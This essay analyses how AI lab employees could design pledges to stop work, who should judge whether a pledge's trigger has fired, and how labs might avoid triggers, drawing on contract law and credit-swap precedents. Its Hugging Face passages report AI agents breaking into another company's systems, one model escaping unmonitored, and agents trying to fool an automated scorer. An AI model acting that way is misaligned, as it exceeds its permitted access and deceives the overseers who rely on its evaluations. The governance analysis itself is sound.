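Signatories would have much more trouble getting evidence than Fresenius did. The trial record in Akorn included 1,892 exhibits and 54 depositions, and the letters alone would probably have proved very little. Fresenius had negotiated a right of access before it knew it would need one. Employees have no such right unless the lab grants it, so a right to inspect records may help them more than a better definition of "reckless". The process was also slow enough that a lab could release several models before it ended. Almost a year passed between Akorn's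 first bad quarter and Fresenius's decision to leave the deal, and the court took several more months.

### Carve-outs

Drafters now add long lists of exceptions, called carve-outs. Akorn's contract excluded the effects of general economic conditions, changes in the law, wars, natural disasters and problems across the drug industry. Under some of these exceptions, including those for the industry and the economy, if Akorn suffered disproportionately compared with its competitors, the extra harm still counted. Akorn blamed "industry headwinds", but Laster found that its problems were specific to the company, and that it had suffered disproportionately in any case.

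Akorn also argued that Fresenius had known about the risks when it signed. Laster rejected this because the contract had no exception for known risks. A lab could make the same argument to employees who joined knowing that AI was dangerous, so a pledge should say that employees' prior knowledge of a danger doesn't excuse the lab for making it worse.

A pledge with a carve-out might read:

> We will stop work if the lab's safety practices become materially worse than on the day we signed. Changes that all leading labs have made do not count, unless this lab's practices have worsened clearly more than theirs.

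This would suit signatories who want their lab to be no worse than its competitors, but it would be useless to those who object to the race as a whole, because a decline that every lab shares would never trigger the pledge.

A more useful carve-out covers warning signs. Under Akorn's contract, a lower share price or a missed forecast didn't count as a material adverse effect, but its cause could. A pledge could treat a bad test score or a critical news story the same way. Neither would start a walkout, but the adjudicator could investigate what caused it.

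### Experts and arbitrators

Companies that don't want to go to court often agree to use an expert or an arbitrator. In an expert determination, a specialist answers a narrow question, such as how much inventory a business held on the day it was sold. The expert can usually investigate independently and rely on their own knowledge, and the contract makes their answer final except in cases such as fraud or an obvious mistake. An arbitrator is more like a private judge, who hears evidence and arguments from both sides and can decide the whole dispute, including what the contract means and who broke it.

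If the loser ignores an arbitration award, the winner can ask a court to enforce it under special laws. An expert's answer normally binds people only because they agreed to it in a contract, so the winner may have to sue over that contract. American arbitrators can also summon witnesses.

Expert determination suits a pledge better than arbitration does. A security engineer, for example, can determine whether a test machine was connected to the internet without a hearing. Signatories should keep the question narrow, because a security engineer has no special authority on whether the lab was "reckless". Arbitration would handle a broad dispute better, but the lab would have to agree to take part, and it has no duty to do so if it hasn't signed the pledge. Without that agreement, both the expert and the arbitrator depend on whatever documents the lab chooses to provide.

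### The Determinations Committees

A credit default swap works rather like insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named company or government has a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a missed payment. Many people hold swaps on the same borrower, and they need the same answer about whether it has defaulted. *Strengthening DC Governance* (O'Malia, 2025) explains that central clearing of these swaps wouldn't be possible without a single ruling. O'Malia runs the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body behind the standard contracts. Pledge signatories have a similar need, since they may disagree about whether the same trigger has been met.

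Regional panels called Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees make the rulings. Each has 10 voting dealers, mostly large banks, and five voting investors, such as hedge funds, according to ISDA (2016). The committees decide whether a credit event has occurred and whether to hold an auction to settle the contracts, without judging the borrower's conduct or assigning blame.

A ruling on a credit event needs an 80% majority, or 12 of the 15 votes (ISDA, 2012), so the ten dealers need at least two investors to reach that majority. If neither answer gets 12 votes, the question goes to three outside reviewers. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* describes a deadlock over whether government intervention at Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank, was a credit event, which outsiders would have to decide under the rules.

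If each of the 15 members independently has an 80% chance of being right, the committee reaches the right answer about 65% of the time, sends the question outside about 35% of the time, and reaches the wrong answer about once in a million votes. The rule would also help a pledge in which 100 signatories vote. When 50 votes are enough, a small shift in opinion can decide the result. If either answer needed 80 votes, nearly every closely divided vote would go to an outsider, so a reassuring memo to staff would make little difference.

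ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023) set a strict timetable. The committee must normally vote by the end of the second business day after it first discusses a question. If the question goes to external review, each side chooses advocates, who have seven business days to submit written arguments, and the reviewers then have five more to decide. An 80% majority can extend these deadlines. The reviewers are senior lawyers, judges and people with at least ten years' relevant experience, drawn from a list the committee approved in advance. A pledge could adopt a similar schedule, but the committees can move this fast partly because they already have the evidence when they start.

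Critics have long worried that members vote on contracts they trade themselves. A member has to stand aside only if it, or a company in its group, is the borrower in question, so a bank that would gain from a particular answer can still vote. In GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?*, a lawyer suggests explicit rules on members' investments and client relationships. An ISDA spokesman replied that public votes and the large majority required protected the process. Requiring a large majority limits what one group can do, but it's a weaker safeguard when most members stand to gain from the same answer. Signatories have this problem, because nearly all would lose pay if they voted yes. Publishing their votes by name could also help the lab retaliate.

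The industry has since made some changes. Linklaters' *DC Review Report* (2024) independently assessed how the committees work and who sits on them. In July 2025 the committees voted to give control of their rules to a separate body that can't take part in their decisions. O'Malia reports that there was also popular support for adding up to three independent members and requiring adequate reasons for important decisions. Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a draft from March, would have committees seek to publish the main factors behind each ruling. Most questions now lapse if no voting member agrees within two business days to discuss them, and the draft would stop members from quietly declining some questions this way. Signatories could adopt both ideas, and published reasons would show the lab how the adjudicator reads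 the pledge.

The committees can't compel anyone to hand over documents either, which makes them a more realistic model for a pledge than a court. Members have no duty to investigate and must base their votes on information that is public or that the committee can publish. This rule has proved too narrow even for credit derivatives, and in July 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) told the committees to draft rules for receiving confidential information where the law and any secrecy agreements allow it. A pledge may face a bigger information problem, because creditors know when a borrower misses a payment and want their money, but there may be nobody outside a lab who notices when it skips a safety test.

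The committees also rule on contracts that courts will enforce, so a bank that votes against declaring a credit event still has to pay if it loses the vote. But an employee who signed a pledge can disagree with the adjudicator and stay in the job.

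## Who decides that the trigger has fired

Nobody can force a signatory to obey an adjudicator, so it matters a lot whether signatories will accept the ruling. The adjudicator must also be able to find out what happened, have little to gain from either answer, and decide before the lab has moved on. None of the six obvious candidates does well on all four criteria.

| Adjudicator | Information | Independence | Speed | Acceptance by signatories |
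|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | The best available | Poor | Hours or days | High if it rules against itself, low if it clears itself |
| Each signatory alone | Whatever their own job shows them | Their own pay is at stake | Immediate | They accept their own answer but perhaps not a colleague's |
| A vote of signatories | Whatever members may share | Everyone's pay is at stake | Days | High, unless the vote is close |
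| An elected or named panel | Whatever the lab or staff give it | Good, if nobody on it depends on the lab | Days or weeks | Fairly high, if people knew the names when they signed |
| An outside evaluator | Good on whatever the lab opens up | Mixed, since it needs the lab's permission | Weeks or months | Fairly high |
| A regulator or court | Good, where the law lets it demand documents | Good | Months or years | High, but a ruling may never come |

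### The case for letting the lab decide

The lab has most of the evidence and employs the people who can interpret it. It knows what it meant by its wording, and people can inform it without breaking a confidence. It can also act on a ruling immediately, whereas a panel can only tell employees to stop work.

Labs do sometimes rule against themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding model that passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. The company also acted quickly with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that it had concluded "last night" that Astra might be Critical. It paused any work on the model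 that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. An outside panel would probably have taken longer, because it would have had to ask for the test results first.

But a lab doesn't always know what its own models have done. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the attack. The company's monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

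A more serious problem is that, under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, who has the most to lose from a walkout, makes the decision or chooses who does. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can act without its participation, though the board can reverse their decisions.

Signatories could rely on the advisers instead:

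> We will stop work if the lab releases a model after its Safety Advisory Group has recommended against release.

This resembles the override in Alex Turner's proposed review body. It keeps the lab's expertise while taking the decision away from the chief executive. But the advisers would know that a negative recommendation could start a walkout, and that the same leaders decide whether to reappoint them.

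The lab would also be judging whether its own safeguards are good enough. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI counted this among its reasons for concluding that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company had other layers of protection, but its framework doesn't set a required refusal rate, and someone with no stake in the release might have worried more about the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse.

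### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that the company had broken its own framework and therefore California's AI safety law. The framework requires safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High cybersecurity level, including protections against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions). The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have these protections.

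OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. The company called its framework "ambiguous" on the point and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, writing, "From reading the relevant docs … it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

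Both sides can find support in the text. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI could argue that the safeguards exist to deal with that risk and have no purpose without it. Its critics could answer that a company can't move a condition from one column to another after the original wording becomes inconvenient.

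Another part of the framework suggests a middle reading, in which OpenAI could rely on the model's lack of autonomy but would have to demonstrate it with tests. That part lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a company can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment.

This would have been difficult, because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It relied instead on substitutes and expert judgement, including that of the Safety Advisory Group. The evidence in the system card was mixed. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of a set of challenges that required planning an attack in several stages, but US government testers saw it keep finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently.

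So the outcome depends heavily on the burden of proof. OpenAI treated the model as High because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability. If it had applied the same test to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards. Instead, it relied on having no evidence that the model was autonomous enough to be dangerous.

Signatories waiting for a regulator would have had no ruling to act on, because the California Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating. A panel could have interpreted the wording within days, because the framework and system card were public, but it would have needed OpenAI's help to assess the expert judgements about autonomy.

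The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Signatories could adopt this as a rule of interpretation:

> The adjudicator will ignore any explanation of the framework that the lab first published on or after the day it released the model.

A lab with a sensible reading would lose nothing by publishing it early, and employees would have a chance to object.

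### Did the Hugging Face models reach Critical?

The stakes were higher in July because OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, several outside experts argued that the models had reached that level (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

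A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had met the threshold. But he conceded that "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, because the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. The threshold might require something like control over the core of an operating system.

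An adjudicator would also have had trouble with the route through a new kind of attack, which Johnston's doubt doesn't affect. It isn't obvious that Hugging Face counts as well defended, since the agents got in partly by using credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Nobody had given the agents the general goal of attacking the company, which arguably makes the episode more alarming but fits the wording less neatly. The threshold also describes what "a model" can do, whereas hundreds of agents had pooled their work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that this may have amplified their abilities well beyond those of any single agent. The adjudicator would have had to decide whether to assess one agent or the whole group.

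OpenAI didn't answer the critics directly. A spokesperson said that the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a report. On 7 August OpenAI said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, at High, but it didn't give a level for the other, an unreleased research model that had done most of the damage. Its 26 August account describes the attack in detail and mentions that the company quarantined the research model's weights, but it doesn't give that model's level either. OpenAI apparently still hadn't published the level by December.

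OpenAI ruled much more clearly on Astra, which took no part in the breach. On 18 August the company said the model might have reached Critical, and two weeks later it confirmed that it had. In tests led by experts, Astra had broken out of a well-defended browser and gained full administrator control of a well-defended operating system. This was close to the kind of proof Johnston had thought the threshold might require. OpenAI has since released Astra.

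A pledge that relied on the lab's own finding would therefore not have been triggered by the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could avoid the trigger by publishing no ruling on whether the model was below Critical. An adjudicator needs the power to open a case when signatories ask. With that power, it could have asked OpenAI to run Astra's tests on the quarantined model.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI panel

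OpenAI and Microsoft also had to settle who would apply the AGI clause in their contract. Originally, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. Willison recounts that an earlier agreement also reportedly tied AGI to whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. The companies changed the process in October 2025, when OpenAI announced that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI it made.

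The change made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, which would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft therefore needed protection against a false trigger. Under a pledge, the lab instead gains by never admitting that a trigger has fired. A panel that can only check the lab's declarations would protect the lab from false triggers but would not help signatories when the lab fails to declare a real one.

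The panel lasted only six months, until the companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026, a change that The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports. It apparently never had a declaration to verify, so we can learn little from it about how experts would have applied such a vague definition.

### What an outside evaluator can conclude

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach is a better test of what outsiders can do. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and arranged for them to talk with staff. OpenAI (2026) said on 29 July that this work was under way, and the groups published a 91-page analysis four weeks later.

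With their access, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, and nobody could have corrected them from outside OpenAI.

But OpenAI had asked the evaluators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Staff had first noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. If a pledge's trigger had been "the lab keeps testing after it learns that a model has reached the internet", the evaluators' evidence, though excellent, would have covered the wrong week. An adjudicator who can't choose which dates to examine may be unable to answer the question signatories care about.

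Even an evaluator with full access may reach a conclusion that is hard to use. For example, it might find that a lab is probably right to claim that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because the models aren't yet capable enough to cause one, but that the lab's evidence is too weak to rule out a higher risk.

This conclusion would support opposite rulings under two very similar triggers. Signatories who had promised to stop work when "the risk is no longer low" would keep working, based on the evaluator's best guess, but they would probably stop if the trigger were "the lab can't show that the risk is low".

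The evaluator may also see evidence that the lab keeps from the public. If that evidence shows that the lab's monitoring is weaker than its published report suggests, signatories who read only the report will be too optimistic. This is a strong argument for having an evaluator with access, but signatories would need to trust the evaluator a great deal to give up their jobs over evidence they can't see.

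### Regulators and courts

A regulator has legal powers that a panel lacks, but only over conduct that the law covers. Neither California's disclosure rules nor its enforcement rules covered the July breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A regulator could therefore honestly find no violation even after the kind of event that signatories had feared.

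Officials can still apply pressure. In a letter to OpenAI dated 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The copy from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites news stories by Reuters and Tom's Hardware, which suggests the officials relied at least partly on press reports. Not For Private Gain argues that attorneys general have already secured commitments from OpenAI about decisions like these, including how to supervise a model and when to resume testing. If so, they may be able to demand answers that employees can't.

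A court is slower and needs someone with a legal claim to bring the case. Signatories could sensibly treat an official finding against the lab as conclusive, but they shouldn't require one. A finding could take years, and a decision not to prosecute may reflect the regulator's budget more than the lab's conduct.

### Does a third party only move the problem?

The 2026 proposal for a shared resignation agreement raised the worry that appointing an outside adjudicator only passes a hard question to someone else. The Hugging Face dispute lends this worry some support, because a panel would have found the phrase "of all severity levels" as puzzling as Johnston did and would have known less about the exploits than OpenAI's own engineers.

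Still, a panel would have helped. It gives a single answer, whereas a hundred signatories might disagree, and its members don't lose their salaries if they decide the trigger has fired. It can also settle what a phrase means before anyone has to apply it. Signatories could have asked in January, when no model's release depended on the answer, whether "large-scale internal deployment" carried an unstated condition about autonomy. The panel could then have published its interpretation, and managers would have known what the phrase covered.

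Signatories who use a third party still have to agree on who it should be. People who disagree about AI risk will want different judges, and they can easily end up arguing about the membership instead of the wording. But they can have that argument before they sign, and anyone who dislikes the result can decline to join.

### Choosing the panel

The outsiders who spoke up in both disputes were independent of OpenAI, but most of them worked for groups that campaign for stricter AI safety rules. The lab, and probably some signatories, would discount a ruling from a panel of such people, even a correct one. Evaluators could be suspected of favoring the lab, because they need a lab's permission to do their next study. Former employees understand the work best, but they often still hold shares in the lab.

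One biased member can make a panel much less reliable. Suppose a panel has five members who decide by majority, and each independently reaches the right answer 80% of the time. The panel will recognise a real breach about 94% of the time. This falls to 82% if one member always sides with the lab, and to 51% if two do. Similarly, the chance of a false trigger rises from about 6% to 18% if one member always votes to fire the trigger, and to 49% if two do.

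These figures are also too optimistic, since all five members would read the same documents. If the lab leaves a damaging test out of those documents, five members may judge whether the trigger has fired no better than one would.

The committees that rule on credit defaults let members vote on contracts they trade, and a pledge should have stricter rules. It could bar from voting anyone who holds shares in an AI lab, has recently worked for one, or expects to be paid by one. This would exclude many of the people who know most about AI, but they could still give evidence to the panel. Retired judges, safety engineers from other industries and academics with no money at stake could do the voting.

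Signatories might choose two panel members and let the lab choose two, and those four would pick the fifth. A lab that took part would find it harder to dismiss the result and might be more willing to hand over documents. If the lab refused to take part, the signatories could ask a university or professional body to fill its places. The signatories could more simply elect the whole panel themselves, but candidates might then compete by promising to be tough or lenient.

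### The standard of proof

A panel also needs to know how sure it must be that the trigger has fired before it says so. The earlier formula gives signatories different figures because they weigh the harm of false and missed triggers differently. The group has to agree on one figure, and those who want a much higher one may prefer not to sign.

Triggers with two parts need extra care. Suppose the trigger is that a model has reached Critical and the lab lacks the required safeguards. The panel thinks each part is 60% likely, so it finds both more likely than not and rules that the trigger has fired. But if the two parts are independent, the chance that both are true is only

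0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

A signatory who wanted to act only if the trigger was more than 50% likely to have fired would walk out on weaker evidence than she had agreed to. For the whole trigger to reach 50%, each part would have to be about 71% likely. The pledge should therefore apply its standard to the whole trigger, or deliberately set different standards for the parts.

It may be better to use different standards of proof for a model's abilities and the lab's safeguards. Nobody can yet prove what a model can do, and OpenAI itself acts when it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, so signatories can hold the lab to the same test. It is usually easier to establish whether a safeguard exists, so the panel could require a showing that the safeguard is more likely than not missing.

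### If the panel can't get the facts

An honest adjudicator may end up with only a best guess and reasons to doubt it. A panel that can answer only yes or no would have to hide that uncertainty, and its members would probably lean towards no, since few people want to end a hundred careers on a guess. The panel should be able to say that it couldn't determine whether the trigger had fired, and explain why.

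The reason a lab doesn't provide evidence matters, because a lab that refuses to hand over a test result is in a very different position from one that has no such test. A lab might also be legally barred from showing the panel a classified contract, in which case the panel can infer almost nothing about the lab's conduct from the refusal. Someone with the right clearance might be able to examine the contract, but probably couldn't explain the ruling to the signatories.

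A pledge could deal with the more common cases like this:

> The panel will answer "yes", "no" or "we could not find out", and will publish a list of what it asked for and what it received. If the panel could not find out because the lab refused a lawful request, we will stop work on that model. If no reliable test exists, the panel will assume the model has the ability in question.

Stopping work on one model is milder than a full walkout, which seems right when nobody has established a breach. Signatories inside the lab could also tell the panel which documents to ask for, although California's whistleblower law may not protect them if they do.

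The final sentence of that draft is the most demanding. Under it, OpenAI would have lost the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute on either reading of "in conjunction with", unless the company already had the safeguards. It would also apply to many other models, because good tests are often developed after the abilities they measure have appeared. Signatories who don't want to stop work that often could apply the assumption only at the highest capability thresholds, where a missed trigger would do the most harm.

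## How a lab could design around a known trigger

Even a panel that gets every fact right can rule only on the trigger as written. The lab will also have read the trigger, and if it wants to carry on, it can look for a way to do what signatories feared without meeting the wording. Labs also change their policies, tests and access rules for ordinary reasons, and these changes can just as completely keep a pledge from taking effect. Outsiders often can't tell whether a lab avoided the trigger on purpose, so the table also gives an honest reason for each route.

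| What the lab does | A trigger this defeats | An honest reason for doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its policy | The lab breaks its current safety framework | The old policy works badly |
| Doesn't declare a threshold reached | The lab keeps training a model it has declared Critical | The tests are inconclusive |
| Redefines a threshold or safeguard | A model passes the autonomy threshold without stronger security | The old definition missed the real danger |
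| Tests late or narrowly | A model scores above 50% on a hacking test | Good tests take time |
| Keeps a model internal | The lab releases a model before its risk report | The model isn't ready for customers |
| Moves work to a partner | The lab trains a model above a compute limit | The partner has the computers |
| Restricts who knows | An employee reports a breach in writing | Leaks would help attackers |
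| Moves in small steps | The lab cuts testing by more than 20% between releases | Each test has become quicker |

### Rewriting the policy

On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). Readers of Google's announcement could easily have missed the change. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to the company that the closest the post came to mentioning it was a vague commitment to "pursue AI responsibly".

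Suppose staff had pledged in 2024 to stop work if Google broke its AI Principles. The Pentagon contract of April 2026 wouldn't have triggered the pledge, because the Principles no longer ruled out weapons by then. Signatories would have had to act 14 months earlier, when Google had removed its promises about weapons but had not yet signed the contract. There is no public evidence that Google removed them with this contract in mind, and Demis Hassabis attributes the change to a more dangerous world, but the pledge would have failed whatever the motive.

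Anthropic made a much smaller change in May 2025, but the timing was more awkward. Its policy required protections called ASL-3 for models above certain thresholds, including security against theft of the model's weights. A footnote listed attackers that this security didn't have to stop. Until 14 May it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

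Anthropic gave reasons for the change. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats its safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated AI research, it worried about models sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft. Critics could answer that a stolen model may spread to many users, and that outside hackers often get in through an employee's account.

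The timing made some people suspect that Anthropic couldn't meet the old wording. Holden Karnofsky's account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) suggests a more innocent explanation, that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it had to stop even skilled engineers with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it had never covered sophisticated insiders, and he believes the company probably met that weaker standard. Even if the revision settled an honest disagreement, it did so in favour of the easier reading. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Opus 4 would have met the old standard on the day of its release.

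### Thresholds that nobody declares

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic itself argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt similar pressure to say that Anthropic's safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

A lab can give in to this pressure without lying. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, which doesn't prove they are dangerous. Longer laboratory trials might, but by the time one ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says it added the safeguards as a precaution in such cases. OpenAI, by contrast, apparently never disclosed whether the research model in the Hugging Face breach had reached the Critical threshold.

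An outside review can at least show how thin the evidence is. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The judgement about the model's ability rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR's conclusion doesn't mean that the model had crossed the threshold, so a trigger that requires a declared crossing would still not have fired.

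A lab may be more willing to admit it has crossed a threshold when doing so has fewer consequences. In August 2026, according to the investor news site Webull, Anthropic said it was acting as though its models could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under version 3.0 of its policy, neither of the two weapons thresholds required the company to pause. This fits the theory, but the models had also improved, which could explain the statement too.

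### Redefining the threshold

Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help as a threshold for stronger protections. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which only prompts more testing and faster preparation, and added a new threshold for AI research. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were. That is a sensible reason, but a pledge tied to protections at "the self-copying threshold" would have lost its trigger.

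A clarification can have a similar effect. Version 3.0's research threshold referred to two years of AI progress in one year, and some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities overall, and said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy. But progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without doubling progress. The threshold is therefore probably harder to reach under Anthropic's reading.

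A lab can redefine the safeguards. Anthropic says it could have defined its still undefined higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined "the intended spirit" of the policy. It openly withdrew the commitment instead, so employees at least knew which commitment was gone.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz expects a lab to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the lab to act as though it had crossed. He would still prefer labs to honour thresholds even when they think those thresholds shouldn't count. Signatories have a particular reason to agree, because they have to take the lab's word that a model seems harmless.

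### Late tests and internal models

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques that can reveal more of a model's ability, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. The new version of the policy doubled the maximum interval between rounds to six months and dropped the numerical margin.

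The company said that three-month rounds had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and it judged the lapses to pose minimal risk. Both claims are plausible, but the same lab missed the requirement, judged the miss harmless and relaxed the requirement. A lab acting in bad faith could follow the same steps.

A clause like the earlier one on cancelled tests, which borrows from the prevention doctrine, wouldn't cover a test that the lab runs badly. Signatories would have to specify which tools the model gets and how many attempts it is allowed, and update both as methods improve.

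A lab can avoid any trigger that depends on release by keeping the model internal. Even Anthropic's Risk Reports can leave out some internal models. Anthropic promises to include at least those it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but a lab could stay outside that category by having a person approve each experiment. A trigger could instead apply once more than, say, 50 employees use a model for their daily work. Staff could observe this more easily than they could judge the model's autonomy.

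### J.Crew and the use of affiliates

A trigger about what "the lab" does may not cover its partners. Google, for example, has invested in Jeff Dean's new company, which aims to automate research. A trigger about Google's own research wouldn't apply to that company, though nothing suggests that Google invested in it to avoid a commitment.

The clothing retailer J.Crew showed how far a company can take this. It owed about $1.5 billion on a loan secured partly by its trademarks. The loan agreement's limits applied to restricted subsidiaries but not to unrestricted ones. One clause let J.Crew invest $150 million in restricted subsidiaries that hadn't guaranteed the loan, and another allowed $100 million of investments generally. A third let the subsidiaries that hadn't guaranteed the loan pass what they received to an unrestricted subsidiary.

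In December 2016, J.Crew combined the two allowances to move 72% of its US trademark rights, valued at $250 million, to a restricted subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. That subsidiary used the further clause to transfer them to an unrestricted subsidiary, beyond the lenders' reach. In 2017, J.Crew used the trademarks to back new debt, which it offered to other creditors in exchange for their existing debt. Lenders objected, but for each step J.Crew could point to a clause that permitted it.

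A lab could combine a pledge's exceptions to avoid a trigger. Suppose a pledge exempts both models that the lab shares with research partners and work that partners do independently. The lab could give a half-trained model to a company it partly owns, and that company could finish the training.

Many lenders now ask for a "J.Crew blocker", a clause against such transfers. Some blockers cover only intellectual property, so a borrower can still move other valuable assets. Signatories could define "the lab" to include any company the lab controls or supplies with model weights. But a partner's mistake could then start a walkout at the lab, even if the lab couldn't have prevented it.

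### Secrecy and small steps

Restricting access to information leaves the trigger's wording intact but makes it less likely that anyone will report a breach. Again, the motive can be hard to judge. Anthropic narrowed access to its full Risk Reports in July 2026, but under version 2.2 most staff had received only redacted summaries of the reports that preceded them. A trigger would have fired if it compared access with the previous month, but not if it compared access with 2025.

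The choice of comparison also matters when a lab moves in small steps. Chris Painter of METR warned that without binary thresholds, danger could build up slowly with no single moment that raises the alarm. Suppose the trigger is a cut of more than 20% in safety testing between one release and the next. A lab that cuts testing by 15% at each of five releases never meets it, but ends with

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

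of the original testing. If the trigger compares each release with the day of signing, it fires at the second cut, when testing has fallen by about 28%. The cost is that signatories must keep a good record of what the lab did on that day, and the comparison becomes less useful as the lab replaces its old tests.

### Hovnanian's deliberate default

People can also exploit a precise trigger by setting it off when nothing has gone wrong. This nearly happened in 2018 with credit default swaps on the US homebuilder Hovnanian. GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought swaps that would pay out if Hovnanian defaulted. Hovnanian could pay its debts, but GSO offered it cheap refinancing on condition that it miss a payment.

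A Hovnanian subsidiary bought $26 million of the company's own 8% bonds, and Hovnanian agreed not to pay six months' interest on them. That came to

$26 million × 8% ÷ 2 = $1.04 million

which was just above the $1 million minimum for a missed payment to count as a credit event. The only creditor left unpaid would be Hovnanian's own subsidiary. The refinancing also created long-term bonds with a low interest rate, which would trade well below face value. A swap pays the difference between a bond's face value and its market price, and buyers can use the cheapest eligible bond, so the new bonds would increase GSO's payout.

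Solus, a fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued, but a federal judge declined to block the plan. In April the US derivatives regulator warned that manufactured defaults might count as market manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May. GSO and Solus settled at the end of the month, and Hovnanian paid the interest before its 30-day grace period ran out, so the swaps didn't pay out.

In 2019 ISDA published an amendment to the standard contracts under which a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from, or causes, a deterioration in the borrower's finances. This closes the loophole, but the committees that rule on defaults may now have to judge why a borrower missed a payment as well as whether it did.

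A lab could deliberately set off a pledge over something trivial, because signatories can probably use the threat to walk out only once. Managers might choose a quiet week and publish a risk report an hour late. If few people walked out, the lab would have little to fear from the pledge afterwards. Signatories could copy the amendment and count a late report only if it results from, or causes, weaker safety checks, but a lab would then argue that every late report was harmless.

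### Drafting against avoidance

The simplest protection is a sentence about the pledge's purpose:

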